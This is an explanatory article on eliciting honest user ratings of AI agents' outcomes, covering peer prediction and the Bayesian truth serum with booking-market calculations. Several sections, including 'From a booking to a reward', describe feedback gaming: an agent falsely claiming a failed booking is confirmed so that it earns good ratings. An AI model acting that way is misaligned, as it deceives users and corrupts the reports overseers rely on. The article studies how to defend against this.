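# Honest user judgments of outcomes as a signal for training and selecting AI agents

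## Why ask the people an agent affects how it did?

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as sending an email, paying a deposit or changing a booking. A chatbot would only explain how to do these things. Companies that run agents collect users' ratings as both a training signal and a selection signal. A rating is a *training signal* when the developer converts it into reward, a number that the learning algorithm adjusts the agent to increase. When someone uses ratings to rank agents or model versions, or to choose which one to deploy or buy, the ratings are a *selection signal*.

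Both uses assume that the ratings are true. Since the early 2000s, researchers have designed payments that reward people for accurate reports even when nobody can check them (Faltings, *Game-theoretic Mechanisms for Eliciting Accurate Information*, 2023). The best-known schemes are peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum. Researchers in that field call the people who report "agents", but "raters" is clearer when those people are judging an AI agent.

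### What users know and developers do not

Most agent training does not involve users. A developer pairs each task with an automatic check, such as a suite of software tests, and rewards the agent when the check passes. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes how researchers rewrite tasks to fit a checker, drop tasks that are hard to check, or grade only some aspects of the work. This is a bigger problem for errands than for code repairs, because purchases and schedules also depend on a particular person's preferences. A program can confirm that an agent submitted an order form, but, as *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) points out, a submitted form does not fully capture those preferences.

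Somebody therefore has to look at the result, and the developer is badly placed to do it. In *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*, Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues (2026) graded assistants on whether the business's records ended up with the booking, for the right person, and nothing else. Three general-purpose models with basic instructions completed between 50% and 64% of the errands. The team, which works for the maker of a rival assistant, could grade this way because it had built the simulated businesses and mailboxes itself. A developer with real customers has the conversation and the agent's log, but not the restaurant's reservation book. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) met a similar limit in studying 1.5 million conversations between people and the assistant Claude. They mostly measured the potential for harm, because such data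 often do not show what users go on to do.

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives evidence that an AI model grading an exchange in the user's place would miss some of what the user's feedback provides. In 1,000 cases from real conversations where a user had objected to a reply, a large and a small language model each revised the reply twice, once with the user's comment and once without it. The large model resolved the user's complaint in 89% of cases with the comment and 70% without it; the small model did so in 53% and 26%. An AI judge then compared the pairs in which only the revision made with the comment had resolved the complaint. It preferred that revision in 34% of the large model's pairs and 54% of the small model's.

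These figures are rough because another AI judge determined what counted as resolved, and it agreed only weakly with human judgments (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The same team also planted errors in good replies, so the right answer was known. In that test, agreement with humans was high, and simulated user comments raised the small model's repair rate from 43% to 78%.

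User feedback also costs model providers nothing, whereas they must pay annotators (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*). Developers already train on it, as in *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026). The software company Cursor also does so, and produces a new version of a coding model as often as every five hours (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*). Training on user feedback can improve a model substantially. The Qwen Team trained a coding model on conversations with senior engineers, once ignoring the engineers' reactions and once using them as reward and penalty. The second method raised the score from 14.8% to 28.1% on a company benchmark and from 54.2% to 59.8% on a public one.

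### Judging the outcome, not the conversation

An *outcome judgment* is a person's report of whether the result was good for them, regardless of how pleasant or diligent the agent seemed. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) makes this distinction for automatic graders. In its example, an agent finds the right product and then meets a login wall, so it did its part well but the user still has nothing in the basket. The simplest outcome judgment is a single bit, like the "outcome verdict" in *Learning on the Job* (2026). The everyday equivalent is a customer confirming that the company has solved the problem.

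A thumbs-up is usually a judgment of the reply rather than its outcome, because a user who presses the button seconds after reading hasn't yet seen any consequences. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters with a 200-person study. Participants shopped with the help of a chatbot, decided whether to buy, and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirements, and everyone rated the chatbot again.

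| How the team had trained the chatbot | Rating on the spot | Rating after the result | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| On feedback given at once | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| On feedback given after a simulated result | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

A company choosing between these two chatbots on immediate ratings would have found almost no difference, and the slight difference favoured the worse one. The feedback used in training came from a language model playing the user, but the ratings in the table came from real people. Longer tasks may narrow the gap without any special effort. Jackson and colleagues expect that as agents work unattended for hours, feedback will become rarer but "crisper", since the user will be looking at finished work.

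Sometimes the person best placed to judge an agent's work is not the one who gave the instruction. An *affected user* is anyone who bears the result of that work. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, mention a booking agent that cancels another passenger's travel. That passenger may never learn that an agent was involved, and a rating button in a chat window reaches only the person in the chat. They searched 63 public papers and documents about agent systems for ways people could challenge what an agent had done, and found one clearly visible in only one document. Companies may have complaint routes that they do not publish, so the count does not show how rare such routes are in practice.

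### From a booking to a reward

A traveller asks an agent to book a flight. The booking tool returns an error, but the agent replies that the flight is confirmed. Williams and colleagues built one of their test environments around this situation. There are several steps between the failed booking and the agent's eventual reward, and the traveller's judgment can go wrong at each.

First, a user's rating depends on what the user can see. The traveller sees the closing message but not the error, so they may not learn the result until check-in. If they rate the agent before then, they are rating its message rather than the result.

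Users make honest mistakes even when they can see the whole result. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), who studied programmers at Google in *Reading Between the Lines*, caution that a user may be content with a plausible answer that is subtly wrong, or annoyed by a correct one that they do not understand.

The user's report may then differ from what they believe. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004), which introduced peer prediction, lists some reasons: raters like to be nice, fear retaliation, have conflicts of interest, or care how their opinions make them look. Users can also gain money from a false report. Faltings gives the example of internet customers who are owed compensation for a poor connection and so have a motive to report one.

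Many users report nothing. The programmers in the study by Nam and colleagues pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down on 0.6% of turns and in 2% of conversations. Those who do respond are not a random sample. In the conversations that the Qwen Team analysed, 20.0% of users' follow-up messages expressed disapproval, 3.5% expressed approval, and the rest were neutral. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) puts positive feedback at 1.25% of messages and suggests that satisfied users often just leave.

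Some invented numbers show what silence can do. Let 1,000 people use an agent that serves 900 of them well. If one in fifty of the satisfied and one in five of the disappointed leave a rating, the developer receives 18 good ratings and 20 bad ones. Every rating is honest, and an agent that succeeds nine times in ten looks worse than a coin toss. (In online marketplaces the distortion mostly runs the other way, towards the top of the scale.)

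Finally, the developer combines the reports, typically by averaging them, and turns the result into a reward or a ranking. Averaging removes independent errors but not errors that many users share, such as those caused by reading the same false confirmation message.

The agent itself can interfere with this process. Training strengthens whatever behaviour precedes a high rating, and a convincing claim to have made a booking may bring a high rating as reliably as a real booking does. *Feedback gaming* is behaviour that raises an agent's ratings without improving the outcome. It mainly affects the early steps, by changing what users see and believe.

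Paying for honesty can give the traveller a reason to report what they believe, but it doesn't correct a mistaken belief. If they haven't seen the error message and sincerely believe they have a seat on the plane, "good" is their honest report and earns the same payment as any other honest report. A large enough payment also persuades more people to respond, and Faltings recommends rewards for this reason, but a flat fee would do that too. Truth-telling schemes differ from a flat fee in that the amount depends on the answer.

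### Scoring rules and equilibrium

A small market of booking agents is enough to show how such rules work. Of the agents on offer, 90% are reliable and 10% are not. A user has a good experience with probability 0.9 if the agent is reliable and 0.3 if it is unreliable. *Experience* here means what the user privately observed of the agent's work, which the theory calls a signal. Everyone knows these figures, but nobody knows which kind of agent they have drawn. The chance that a booking goes well is then

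0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84.

Suppose we eventually learn whether the airline desk finds the reservation. The right payment rule can then get someone to forecast the result honestly, but the most obvious rule rewards exaggeration. Under that rule, the forecaster earns one dollar times the probability they gave to whatever happened. A forecaster who believes the chance of success is 0.84 and says so earns 0.84 × 0.84 + 0.16 × 0.16, or 73 cents on average. Claiming to be certain of success would earn them 84 cents on average.

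A *proper scoring rule* is a payment that is highest, on average, when the forecaster states their true belief. The quadratic rule, for example, pays twice the probability given to the actual result, minus the sum of the squares of all the stated probabilities. Under this rule, the same forecaster earns an average of 73 cents for stating their true belief of 0.84, 68 cents for claiming certainty and 50 cents for saying fifty-fifty. A forecaster who believes *q* but says *p* loses an average of 2(*p* − *q*)² compared with telling the truth. The payer can calculate the payment without knowing *q*.

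The rule needs a result to score against, but a developer who could look up every result would have little need for ratings. The usual substitute is a report from another rater who used the same agent. The other rater also chooses what to say, so each rater's best answer depends on what the others say. Game theorists look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies, one for each person, where nobody gains by changing only their own. In a *truthful equilibrium*, honesty is each rater's best strategy provided the others are honest. There can also be an *uninformative equilibrium*, in which raters do well by giving answers unrelated to their experience.

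The simplest scheme pays each rater a dollar if their report matches another rater's. If all the raters always write "good", they all collect the dollar every time. No rater can earn more by changing their answer, and the developer learns nothing from the reports.

Honesty does worse under this scheme. A user whose booking has failed should think less of the agent, but not much less. Reliable agents are so common that they account for 0.09 of the 0.16 probability of a bad experience, so the chance that this agent is reliable falls only from 0.90 to 0.56. The next user still has a 0.64 chance of a good experience with it. If the next user reports honestly, the first user can expect 64 cents for reporting "good" and 36 cents for truthfully reporting "bad".

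## How does peer prediction make an honest report pay?

A rule called *output agreement* pays raters when their reports match. It works well when the honest answer is also the most likely one. In the ESP game, which von Ahn and Dabbish described in 2004, two strangers saw the same picture and scored points by typing the same label. Faltings credits those labels with training the first practical computer vision systems, but they left out some of what the players knew. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) gives the example of a player who recognises an Iberian lynx but does better to type "lynx", because the partner probably can't tell one lynx from another.

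Output agreement does more harm with booking agents because it discourages "bad" reports, which the developer needs most. A user whose booking failed would expect to earn more by reporting honestly only if they thought the next user was more likely to have a bad experience than a good one. In this market, 90% of the agents are reliable, and that share would have to be below 78% for honesty to earn more.

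### Paying for the forecast behind the report

A bad experience does tell the user something. It lowers the next user's chance of a good experience from 0.84 to 0.64. The method that Miller and colleagues devised makes use of that change:

1. The user reports "good" or "bad".
2. The developer calculates how likely a person with that experience should think it that another user of the same agent will report "good".
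3. The developer picks another user of the agent, the *peer*, and pays the first user by applying a proper scoring rule to the forecast, with the peer's report as the result.

The user never has to state a probability or do any arithmetic. The developer does it all with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. After a good experience, the chance that the agent is reliable rises to 0.81 / 0.84 = 0.964, so the forecast that goes with a report of "good" is

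0.964 × 0.9 + 0.036 × 0.3 = 0.879.

After a bad experience that chance falls to 0.5625, and the forecast is

0.5625 × 0.9 + 0.4375 × 0.3 = 0.6375.

Putting these forecasts into the quadratic rule, with one dollar as the unit, gives four possible payments.

| | Peer reports "good" | Peer reports "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| User reports "good" | 97 cents | −54 cents |
| User reports "bad" | 74 cents | 19 cents |

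A user whose booking failed expects the peer to report "good" with probability 0.6375. Reporting "bad" therefore earns that user 54 cents on average, and reporting "good" earns 42 cents. A satisfied user expects 79 cents for "good" and 67 cents for "bad". The gain from honesty is the same for both, because lying amounts to submitting the other forecast, which costs twice the square of the error:

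2 × (0.879 − 0.6375)² ≈ 0.116, or 11.6 cents.

Satisfied users earn more than disappointed ones, but this gives no one a reason to lie, since users can't choose what happened to them. The developer can add 54 cents to every payment so that no one ever owes money, without changing the 11.6-cent difference.

Any proper scoring rule would work. Miller and colleagues compared three and found none clearly best, but the logarithmic rule's penalty grows without limit as the forecast probability of what happens approaches zero. Their proof also covers ratings with more than two grades. It requires different experiences to lead to different forecasts. They call this condition *stochastic relevance* and show that it fails only by coincidence.

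The reward for honesty is very small when the two forecasts are close. If the unreliable agents gave users a good experience 80% of the time instead of 30%, the forecasts would be 0.891 and 0.882, and honesty would be worth less than 0.02 cents. The method pays well for honesty when agents differ a lot and nobody yet knows which ones are good.

Publishing ratings as they arrive also reduces the reward for honesty. Miller and colleagues describe a version in which users report in sequence, and the developer scores each report against the next one and updates the prior after every report. In the original market, two "good" reports in a row raise the chance that the agent is reliable from 90% to almost 99%. The third user then gains only 0.4 cents from being honest. The developer can avoid this by keeping reports secret until a whole batch is in, but later users must then choose an agent without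 seeing earlier ratings.

Checking the result takes effort, and the incentive to check is weaker than the incentive to report honestly. A user who writes "good" without looking earns 73 cents on average, while one who looks and reports honestly earns 75 cents, less than two cents more. Miller and colleagues propose multiplying all the payments by a constant. If the time a user spends checking a booking is worth 50 cents, the multiplier must be about 27, which puts the payments between roughly −$15 and +$26.

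### When users do not fit the model

These calculations assume that users and the developer start with the same beliefs about the market (a *shared prior*), that users' experiences are independent given the agent's quality, that users care only about the payment, and that the peer is honest. All four assumptions may fail for real users of AI agents.

The shared prior matters because, under the quadratic rule, a user earns most from the report whose forecast is closest to their own belief about what the peer will report. The midpoint between the two forecasts, 0.6375 and 0.879, is 0.758. A user earns more by reporting "good" if they put the peer's chance of reporting "good" above 0.758, and by reporting "bad" if they put it lower, whatever happened to their own booking.

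A sceptic who thinks that only half of all agents are reliable puts the chance that the peer reports "good" at 0.75 after a good experience, so reporting "bad" earns a higher reward. An enthusiast who thinks that 97% are reliable puts that chance at 0.79 after a bad experience, so reporting "good" earns more. The developer's rule therefore rewards both for lying. Such disagreements are common. Lehmann points to public datasets in which people's priors about the same question often differ widely.

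Users' tasks and standards also differ. Someone whose agent failed to book a six-flight trip with a dog may reasonably expect it to book the next user's return flight. A traveller who considers a middle seat a bad result knows that most people would not. Both may put the chance that the peer reports "good" above 0.758, in which case reporting "good" pays them better. Miller and colleagues suggest sorting raters into types and calculating a separate forecast for each pair of types, much as film recommendation systems predict one person's ratings from other people's. To do this, the developer would need each user's past ratings.

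The developer also needs a way to estimate the prior. Miller and colleagues propose grouping products by the share of good ratings they received in the past, then counting how many fall into each group. Witkowski and Parkes (2012), in *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior*, point out that the developer can learn the correct prior from these ratings only if people rated honestly without being paid to, in which case the developer doesn't need the mechanism.

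In the booking market, suppose that three in five disappointed users used to write "good" out of kindness. The recorded ratings would then be 96% good for reliable agents and 72% good for unreliable ones. A developer who trusted those records would forecast that a peer reports "good" with probability 0.94 when the user reports "good", and 0.855 when the user reports "bad". Now suppose that everyone else has become honest. A satisfied user believes that the peer will report "good" with probability 0.879, which is closer to 0.855 than to 0.94, and so earns more by reporting "bad". The truthful equilibrium no longer exists, because the developer's forecasts are based on the earlier dishonest ratings. The developer could avoid this problem with an *audit*, in which a trusted party checks the true outcome of a sample of bookings, but audits cost money.

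A failure of independence does not always give users a reason to lie. If an airline's computers are down for a day, a user whose booking failed has even more reason to expect "bad" from a peer who booked that day. The problem is more serious when a user knows something else that helps predict the peer's report. Suppose an agent tells all users that their bookings are confirmed, even those whose bookings failed. A user who phones the airline and learns that their booking failed also knows that most users will only have read the message. That user expects the peer to report "good", and so earns more by reporting "good" too.

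Miller and colleagues liken this kind of rater to a yes-man, who says what the boss is likely to think. They recommend asking about enough separate aspects of the experience that nothing else the rater knows would help predict the peer's answers. The developer of a booking agent can also find the closing message in the log and account for it in the forecast. But if few users look beyond the message, one user's discovery does little to predict the peer's report, and the reward for honesty is small again.

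The method also treats quality as fixed, so a company that updates its model as often as Cursor does would have to find peers who had used the same version, or work out how similar the versions are.

Users who care about something besides the payment need a larger payment to report honestly. If a false report is worth $5 to someone, the developer must multiply the payments by at least 43 to outweigh it, and the gap between the best and worst payment grows to about $65. Large gaps put off people who dislike risk. Miller and colleagues suggest either paying in lottery tickets, so that a higher score means a better chance of a fixed prize, or scoring each user against many peers and paying based on the average score.

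The last assumption is that the peer is honest, or at least that the user believes so. If all users wrote "good" regardless of their experience, each would collect 97 cents, compared with an average of 75 cents for honest reports. Users must also trust that honesty pays in the long run, even if it sometimes loses money. A satisfied user who truthfully reports "good" has a 12% chance of being matched with a peer who reports "bad" and being charged 54 cents. Miller and colleagues worry that people will blame such losses on their honesty rather than on bad luck.

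According to Faltings, no one has used the original method in practice, because it requires that the developer know the raters' beliefs and that all the raters hold the same beliefs.

### Asking before and after

Witkowski and Parkes show that letting users report their prior along with their experience, as Miller and colleagues suggested, does not solve the problem if users report both at the same time. In the booking market, a user with a bad experience could claim to have had a good one and to believe that only 30% of agents are reliable. Together, these lies produce the same forecast as the truth, 0.6375, and earn the same payment.

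Witkowski and Parkes avoid this problem by asking the user twice. Before the agent starts work, the user estimates the chance that another user will have a good experience with it. After seeing the result, the user estimates this chance again. The developer infers that the user had a good experience if the estimate rose and a bad one if it fell. The developer then uses a proper scoring rule to pay for both estimates, scoring them against the experience inferred for the other user.

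This works for both the sceptic and the enthusiast. The sceptic moves from 0.60 up to 0.75 after a good booking, and the enthusiast moves from 0.88 down to 0.79 after a failed one. The developer infers the right experience each time without knowing either person's prior. Users can disagree as much as they like about how good agents generally are, as long as a good experience leads each of them to expect more good experiences for others.

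In another version, the second question is simply "good or bad?" The developer moves the user's first estimate towards the answer and scores the result. With a weight of 0.2 on the answer, for example, a first estimate of 0.84 becomes

0.8 × 0.84 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.872 after "good", and

0.8 × 0.84 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.672 after "bad".

These are close to the forecasts of 0.879 and 0.6375 that the original method derives from the prior. The weight must be no more than twice the difference between the estimates the user would hold after a good and after a bad experience. For the enthusiast this difference is only 0.101, so a weight of 0.2 is just small enough. The developer therefore still needs to know something about users' beliefs, namely the least that an experience will change them. (The first version, with two estimates, does not need even this.)

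Both versions handle only yes-or-no experiences and require the developer to ask the first question before the user knows the result. Witkowski and Parkes imagine a travel site that asks once when the customer books and again after the stay. A developer could just as well ask the first question when a user gives an agent an errand. But there is no such moment for affected users who gave no instruction, like the passenger whose seat an agent cancels for someone else. Two questions are also a lot to ask of users who seldom press even a thumbs button, though payment might change that.

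### Learning how raters differ

Asking for estimates solves the problem of unknown priors but gives the user more work. In *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Users*, Agarwal, Mandal and colleagues (2020) cite a proof by Radanovic and Faltings that no mechanism can give varied raters a strict incentive to be honest if it asks only for their experiences and the designer does not know how those experiences are distributed. Agarwal and colleagues avoid this limit by having each rater judge many tasks and learning from the reports how different raters' judgments are related.

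In one of their numerical examples, a strict rater finds 50% of tasks bad, a lenient one finds 30% bad, and both find the same task bad 20% of the time. If their judgments were unrelated, they would both say "bad" on only 15% of tasks (0.5 × 0.3), so each is more likely to say "bad" when the other does. Output agreement would tempt the strict rater to lie, because when that rater finds a task bad, the lenient one agrees only 40% of the time.

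Agarwal and colleagues instead give a rater one point when the two raters' reports on the same task form a pair that tends to occur together. They subtract a point when the raters' reports on different tasks form such a pair, so always giving the same answer earns nothing overall. In the example, honest reporting earns an average of 0.1 points per task.

With 1,000 raters, there are almost 500,000 pairs of raters to learn about. Agarwal and colleagues reduce this number by grouping raters who report in similar ways. Five groups would leave only 15 combinations, counting each group paired with itself. In an online course where students grade one another's essays, one group might grade accurately and another might give only As and Es. The developer could learn that an A from the second group goes with a B from the first, and reward that pair of grades. In eight real datasets from crowdsourcing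 platforms, a small number of groups captured the differences between raters with little error.

The guarantee is approximate, so raters might still gain a little by lying, up to a limit set by the errors in the grouping and in the estimated relationships. For plain good-or-bad ratings, Agarwal and colleagues think an earlier, simpler multi-task rule would probably handle varied raters without grouping them.

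This approach suits hired raters better than ordinary users. Only one traveller experiences a given booking, so no peer can rate the same one. The developer would have to treat each *agent* as the task and find users who had tried several of the same agents. The theory also assumes that raters can't tell the tasks apart before seeing the results, but users choose their own agents and errands. In *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Tasks*, Mandal, Leifer and colleagues (2016) relax part of this assumption by allowing each task to have its own pattern of responses. They had in mind questions about places in a city, where the usual answer may differ from one café to another. They tested their rule in simulations based on real users' reports.

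*Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (Aznag, Bowers and colleagues, 2026) examines how many tasks two raters must share for payments to reward honesty without any knowledge of the prior. It studies payments whose average measures how closely the two raters' reports are related, using a measure that neither rater can raise by distorting their reports. With three shared tasks or fewer, the only such payment is zero. With four or five tasks and yes-or-no reports, there is exactly one suitable measure, apart from changes of scale, and with six or more, there are others. Even four shared tasks is a lot to require of a person who books two or three trips a year. If the number of tasks can vary, however, suitable payments exist even when raters share fewer than three tasks on average.

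*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which proposes a scheme for evaluating and training language models, addresses the missing prior in another way. It adds separate forecasters, called experts, who predict each participant's answer both with and without knowing another participant's answer. A participant scores higher the more their answer improves the experts' predictions of everyone else's. With the correct forecasts for the booking market, a "bad" that matches a peer's "bad" would score 0.82, while a matching pair of "good" reports would score only 0.04, because everyone already expected "good". Experts that could read the details of each errand might also allow for differences between a six-leg trip and a return flight. If their forecasts were wrong, however, users would have the same reasons to lie as under a wrong prior.

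The developer can also change the question. Witkowski and Parkes suggest asking which of two items is better when nobody has a reason to favour either beforehand. A user who then finds agent A better than agent B should expect the next user to prefer A too, so even paying for simple agreement rewards honesty. Yu (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, extends this idea to whole rankings and lists training language models on human preferences as one use. Each rater's payment depends on how many pairs of items they rank in the same order as one randomly chosen peer. Yu proves that honest rankings earn the most under a broad class of models in which people's rankings vary around a common order, and the raters need not all be alike. The developer would need people who had tried at least two agents, ideally on similar errands, and who had no prior reason to expect one to do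 better. A well-known brand name could give them such a reason and bring the original problem back.

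## How does the Bayesian truth serum differ?

Peer prediction fails when the developer has the wrong prior. The Bayesian truth serum (BTS), which Dražen Prelec of MIT proposed in 2004, gets the missing information from the raters. Each rater answers a question and also forecasts how the others will answer it. For example, a developer might ask a booking agent's users whether their booking turned out well, and what percentage of the agent's other users will say theirs did.

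Prelec designed the scheme for surveys on subjective matters, where nobody can mark the answers right or wrong. *Experimental Philosophy and the Incentivisation Challenge* (Schoenegger, 2021) lists some of the scheme's uses, including predicting demand for new products, collecting experts' views on future energy prices and estimating how common questionable research practices are in psychology.

### Scoring an answer against the forecasts

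BTS rewards an answer for being more common than the raters forecast. A rater who gives answer *k* scores

ln(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ) + α Σⱼ x̄ⱼ ln(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ),

where

- ln is the natural logarithm;
- x̄ₖ is the share of raters who gave answer *k*;
- ȳₖ is the geometric mean of all the raters' forecasts of that share (for *n* raters, the *n*th root of the forecasts multiplied together);
- yⱼ is this rater's own forecast of the share giving answer *j*, and the sum Σⱼ runs over every possible answer;
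- α is a positive number that sets how much forecasting counts.

The first term, the *answer score*, is positive if the answer was more common than forecast and negative if it was less common. The second term, the *forecast score*, is zero for a perfect forecast and negative for any other, so it gives raters a reason to forecast carefully.

In the booking market, a user whose booking failed expects about 36% of the agent's users to report "bad". That user also knows that satisfied users will forecast only 12%, and so expects the average forecast to be about 21%. This user therefore thinks that users, on average, will probably underestimate "bad" and overestimate "good". A satisfied user thinks the opposite, because they expect 88% of reports to be "good" but the average forecast to be only 85%.

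If the agent has many users and they all answer both questions honestly, the answer scores depend on which kind of agent it is.

| | Reliable agent | Unreliable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Share reporting "good" | 90% | 30% |
| Geometric mean of forecasts for "good" | 85.1% | 70.2% |
| Answer score for "good" | +0.056 | −0.850 |
| Share reporting "bad" | 10% | 70% |
| Geometric mean of forecasts for "bad" | 13.5% | 26.1% |
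| Answer score for "bad" | −0.304 | +0.986 |

After a failed booking, the chance that the agent is reliable is 0.5625. The user's expected answer scores are therefore

0.5625 × (−0.304) + 0.4375 × 0.986 = +0.26 for "bad", and

0.5625 × 0.056 + 0.4375 × (−0.850) = −0.34 for "good".

A satisfied user expects +0.02 for "good" and −0.26 for "bad". Honesty pays better in both cases.

After a failed booking, reporting "bad" scores better on average, even though "good" is more likely to beat its forecast. The agent is still more likely than not to be reliable, and if it is, "good" beats its forecast, but only by 90% to 85%. If the agent is unreliable, "bad" beats its forecast by 70% to 26%, a margin large enough to outweigh the lower probability of that case.

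Honest answers also have the highest expected score with other numbers, because the answer score works as a proper scoring rule. Suppose someone has had one bad experience with the agent and hears about one other user's experience. They could then assign a probability to the agent's true type. With many honest raters, the score for "bad" equals the logarithm of that probability, averaged over the other users they might have heard from, plus an amount that is the same for every answer. Reporting "bad" is therefore equivalent to submitting the beliefs of a person who had a bad experience. The logarithmic rule gives raters the highest expected score for submitting their real beliefs, and the developer can apply it without learning the agent's type.

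### What the second question buys, and what it costs

The Bayesian truth serum (BTS) formula doesn't use the developer's prior. In the booking market, old ratings that users had inflated out of kindness could seriously distort peer prediction, but BTS doesn't use old ratings.

The raters must still share a prior, an assumption that *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* calls the biggest barrier to using peer prediction in practice. As Zhang (2013) states it in *Beyond the Bayesian Truth Serum*, everyone who had the same experience must hold the same belief about what other people experienced. A developer could test this by checking whether users who gave the same answer also made similar forecasts. Lehmann found no study that reported doing so.

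BTS also removes the reward for blanket agreement. If all users write "good" and forecast that everyone will, the actual share equals the forecast and they all score zero. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) proves that when everyone in a large group follows the same answering rule, no rule earns a higher average answer score than honesty. However, they earn the same average if everyone reports the opposite of what they experienced.

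The main drawback of BTS is that it needs many raters. Prelec's formula for finite groups adds one imaginary "good" and one imaginary "bad" report so that neither answer has a share of zero, and in a small group these two reports distort the scores. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2014) gives an example with three raters in which a satisfied rater expects a score of −0.45 for telling the truth and +0.30 for lying. In the booking market, a satisfied user does better by reporting "good" only if the agent has about 20 raters or more. A developer who doesn't know the prior can't calculate whether a group is large enough.

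Some honest raters also lose money, because all the scores add up to zero when α is 1. Counting both terms, a satisfied user in the booking market expects −0.01 and a disappointed one +0.06. A flat fee would cover losses of that size, but a user who forecasts that 100% of reports will be "good" scores minus infinity if anyone reports "bad". That forecast also reduces the geometric mean of the forecasts for "bad" to zero, which gives everyone who reported "bad" an infinite score. The developer would have to rule out forecasts of 0% and 100%.

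The scheme also requires a lot of effort from users. They forecast only one percentage for a yes-or-no question, but for a five-star rating they have to forecast a percentage for each number of stars. Few users could follow the formula. According to Lehmann, Prelec suggested not explaining it and instead assuring people that honesty would earn them the most. That is true only if the other raters are honest and the theory's assumptions are met, which nobody can guarantee in advance.

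### A version for three raters

Witkowski and Parkes designed a *robust* BTS that works with as few as three raters, provided that the question has only two possible answers. It asks the same two questions but calculates the payment differently:

1. Each user reports "good" or "bad" and forecasts the share of users who will report "good".
2. For each user, the developer picks two others, a *reference* and a *peer*.
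3. The developer takes the reference's forecast, *y*, and finds its distance from 0 or from 1, whichever is nearer. If the user reported "good", the developer adds this distance to *y*; if the user reported "bad", the developer subtracts it. The result is the user's *shadow forecast*.
4. The developer scores the shadow forecast against the peer's report. A forecast *f* earns 2*f* − *f*² if the peer reported "good" and 1 − *f*² if the peer reported "bad". (This is the quadratic rule, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.)
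5. The developer scores the user's own forecast in the same way and adds the two scores.

The reference's forecast reflects the prior and one experience. A user who knew what the reference had experienced would have two experiences to go on. After a good experience of their own, they would expect more "good" reports than the reference does, and after a bad one, fewer. An honest report moves the forecast in that direction, so the honest shadow forecast is always nearer to the user's true belief than the dishonest one. Under the quadratic rule, the user earns more from the nearer forecast.

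| Reference's experience and forecast | Shadow forecast for "good" | Shadow forecast for "bad" | User's belief after a good experience | User's belief after a bad experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 0.879 | 1.000 | 0.757 | 0.893 | 0.776 |
| Bad, 0.638 | 1.000 | 0.275 | 0.776 | 0.393 |

Suppose a user's booking failed and the reference's went well. The user's belief would be 0.776, which is much closer to 0.757 than to 1, so "bad" is the better report. Users don't know what the reference experienced, but honest reporting pays more either way. With one dollar as the unit, a disappointed user gains about 16 cents on average by reporting honestly, and a satisfied one gains about 3 cents.

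Total payments always lie between zero and two dollars, even when someone forecasts 0% or 100%. The developer can score users in groups of three and publish each group's reports immediately, whereas the original BTS keeps all reports secret until the poll closes. Publishing immediately suits a developer who replaces the agent's model every few hours, although publishing ratings still reduces the reward for honesty.

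The developer can ask both questions after the result, because the forecast that the developer adjusts belongs to someone else and the user can't manipulate it. So the robust BTS, unlike the before-and-after method of Witkowski and Parkes, would let a developer question a passenger whose seat an agent had cancelled. The developer would have to find that passenger and at least two others in the same position, and they would all have to share a prior.

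Later schemes allow more than two answers. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Non-Binary Signals* (Radanovic and Faltings, 2013) does so, also for small groups. Zhang proposed another scheme for three or more raters, which pays them to do the Bayesian updating that the developer cannot do without knowing the prior.

A method that suits a small group of people may not suit a training algorithm. Mytsyk and colleagues used BTS to make a small language model less likely to change its answers to suit the user's opinion. The model generated 64 responses to the same true-or-false question, and these served as the raters. Each response included an answer and a forecast, and its BTS score was its reward. The share of answers that changed under pressure from the user fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. Without the forecast score, the improvement disappeared.

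The robust BTS did not reduce the problem at all, but another scheme, which gives larger rewards for rare answers and uses no forecasts, did. Mytsyk and colleagues therefore suspect that the larger rewards for rare answers caused the improvement, though they trained each version only once. No user judged any outcome in these experiments. The reward reflects the model's existing beliefs, so a developer could not use it to find out whether a traveller got a seat.

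### Finding the surprisingly popular answer

Paying raters and combining their answers are separate problems. A developer could use BTS to make every report honest, average the reports and still draw the wrong conclusion, because an honest majority can be wrong. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) uses the same two questions to correct the majority, by choosing the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

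The main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because they know it is a large and historic city. Those who say no probably know that the capital is Harrisburg and expect to be outnumbered. People who say yes expect nearly everyone to agree, so the average forecast for yes is very high. The actual share of yes answers is lower, which makes "no" the surprisingly popular answer, and it is correct. Weighting the votes by confidence would not have helped, because both groups were about equally confident.

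The same reasoning can expose a bad booking agent that most of its users like. If unreliable agents satisfy 60% of their users instead of 30%, and the rest of the market stays the same, a satisfied user forecasts that 88% of reports will be "good" and a disappointed one forecasts 81%.

| | Reliable agent | Unreliable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Actual share reporting "good" | 90% | 60% |
| Average forecast for "good" | 87% | 85% |
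| Majority answer | good | good |
| Surprisingly popular answer | good | bad |

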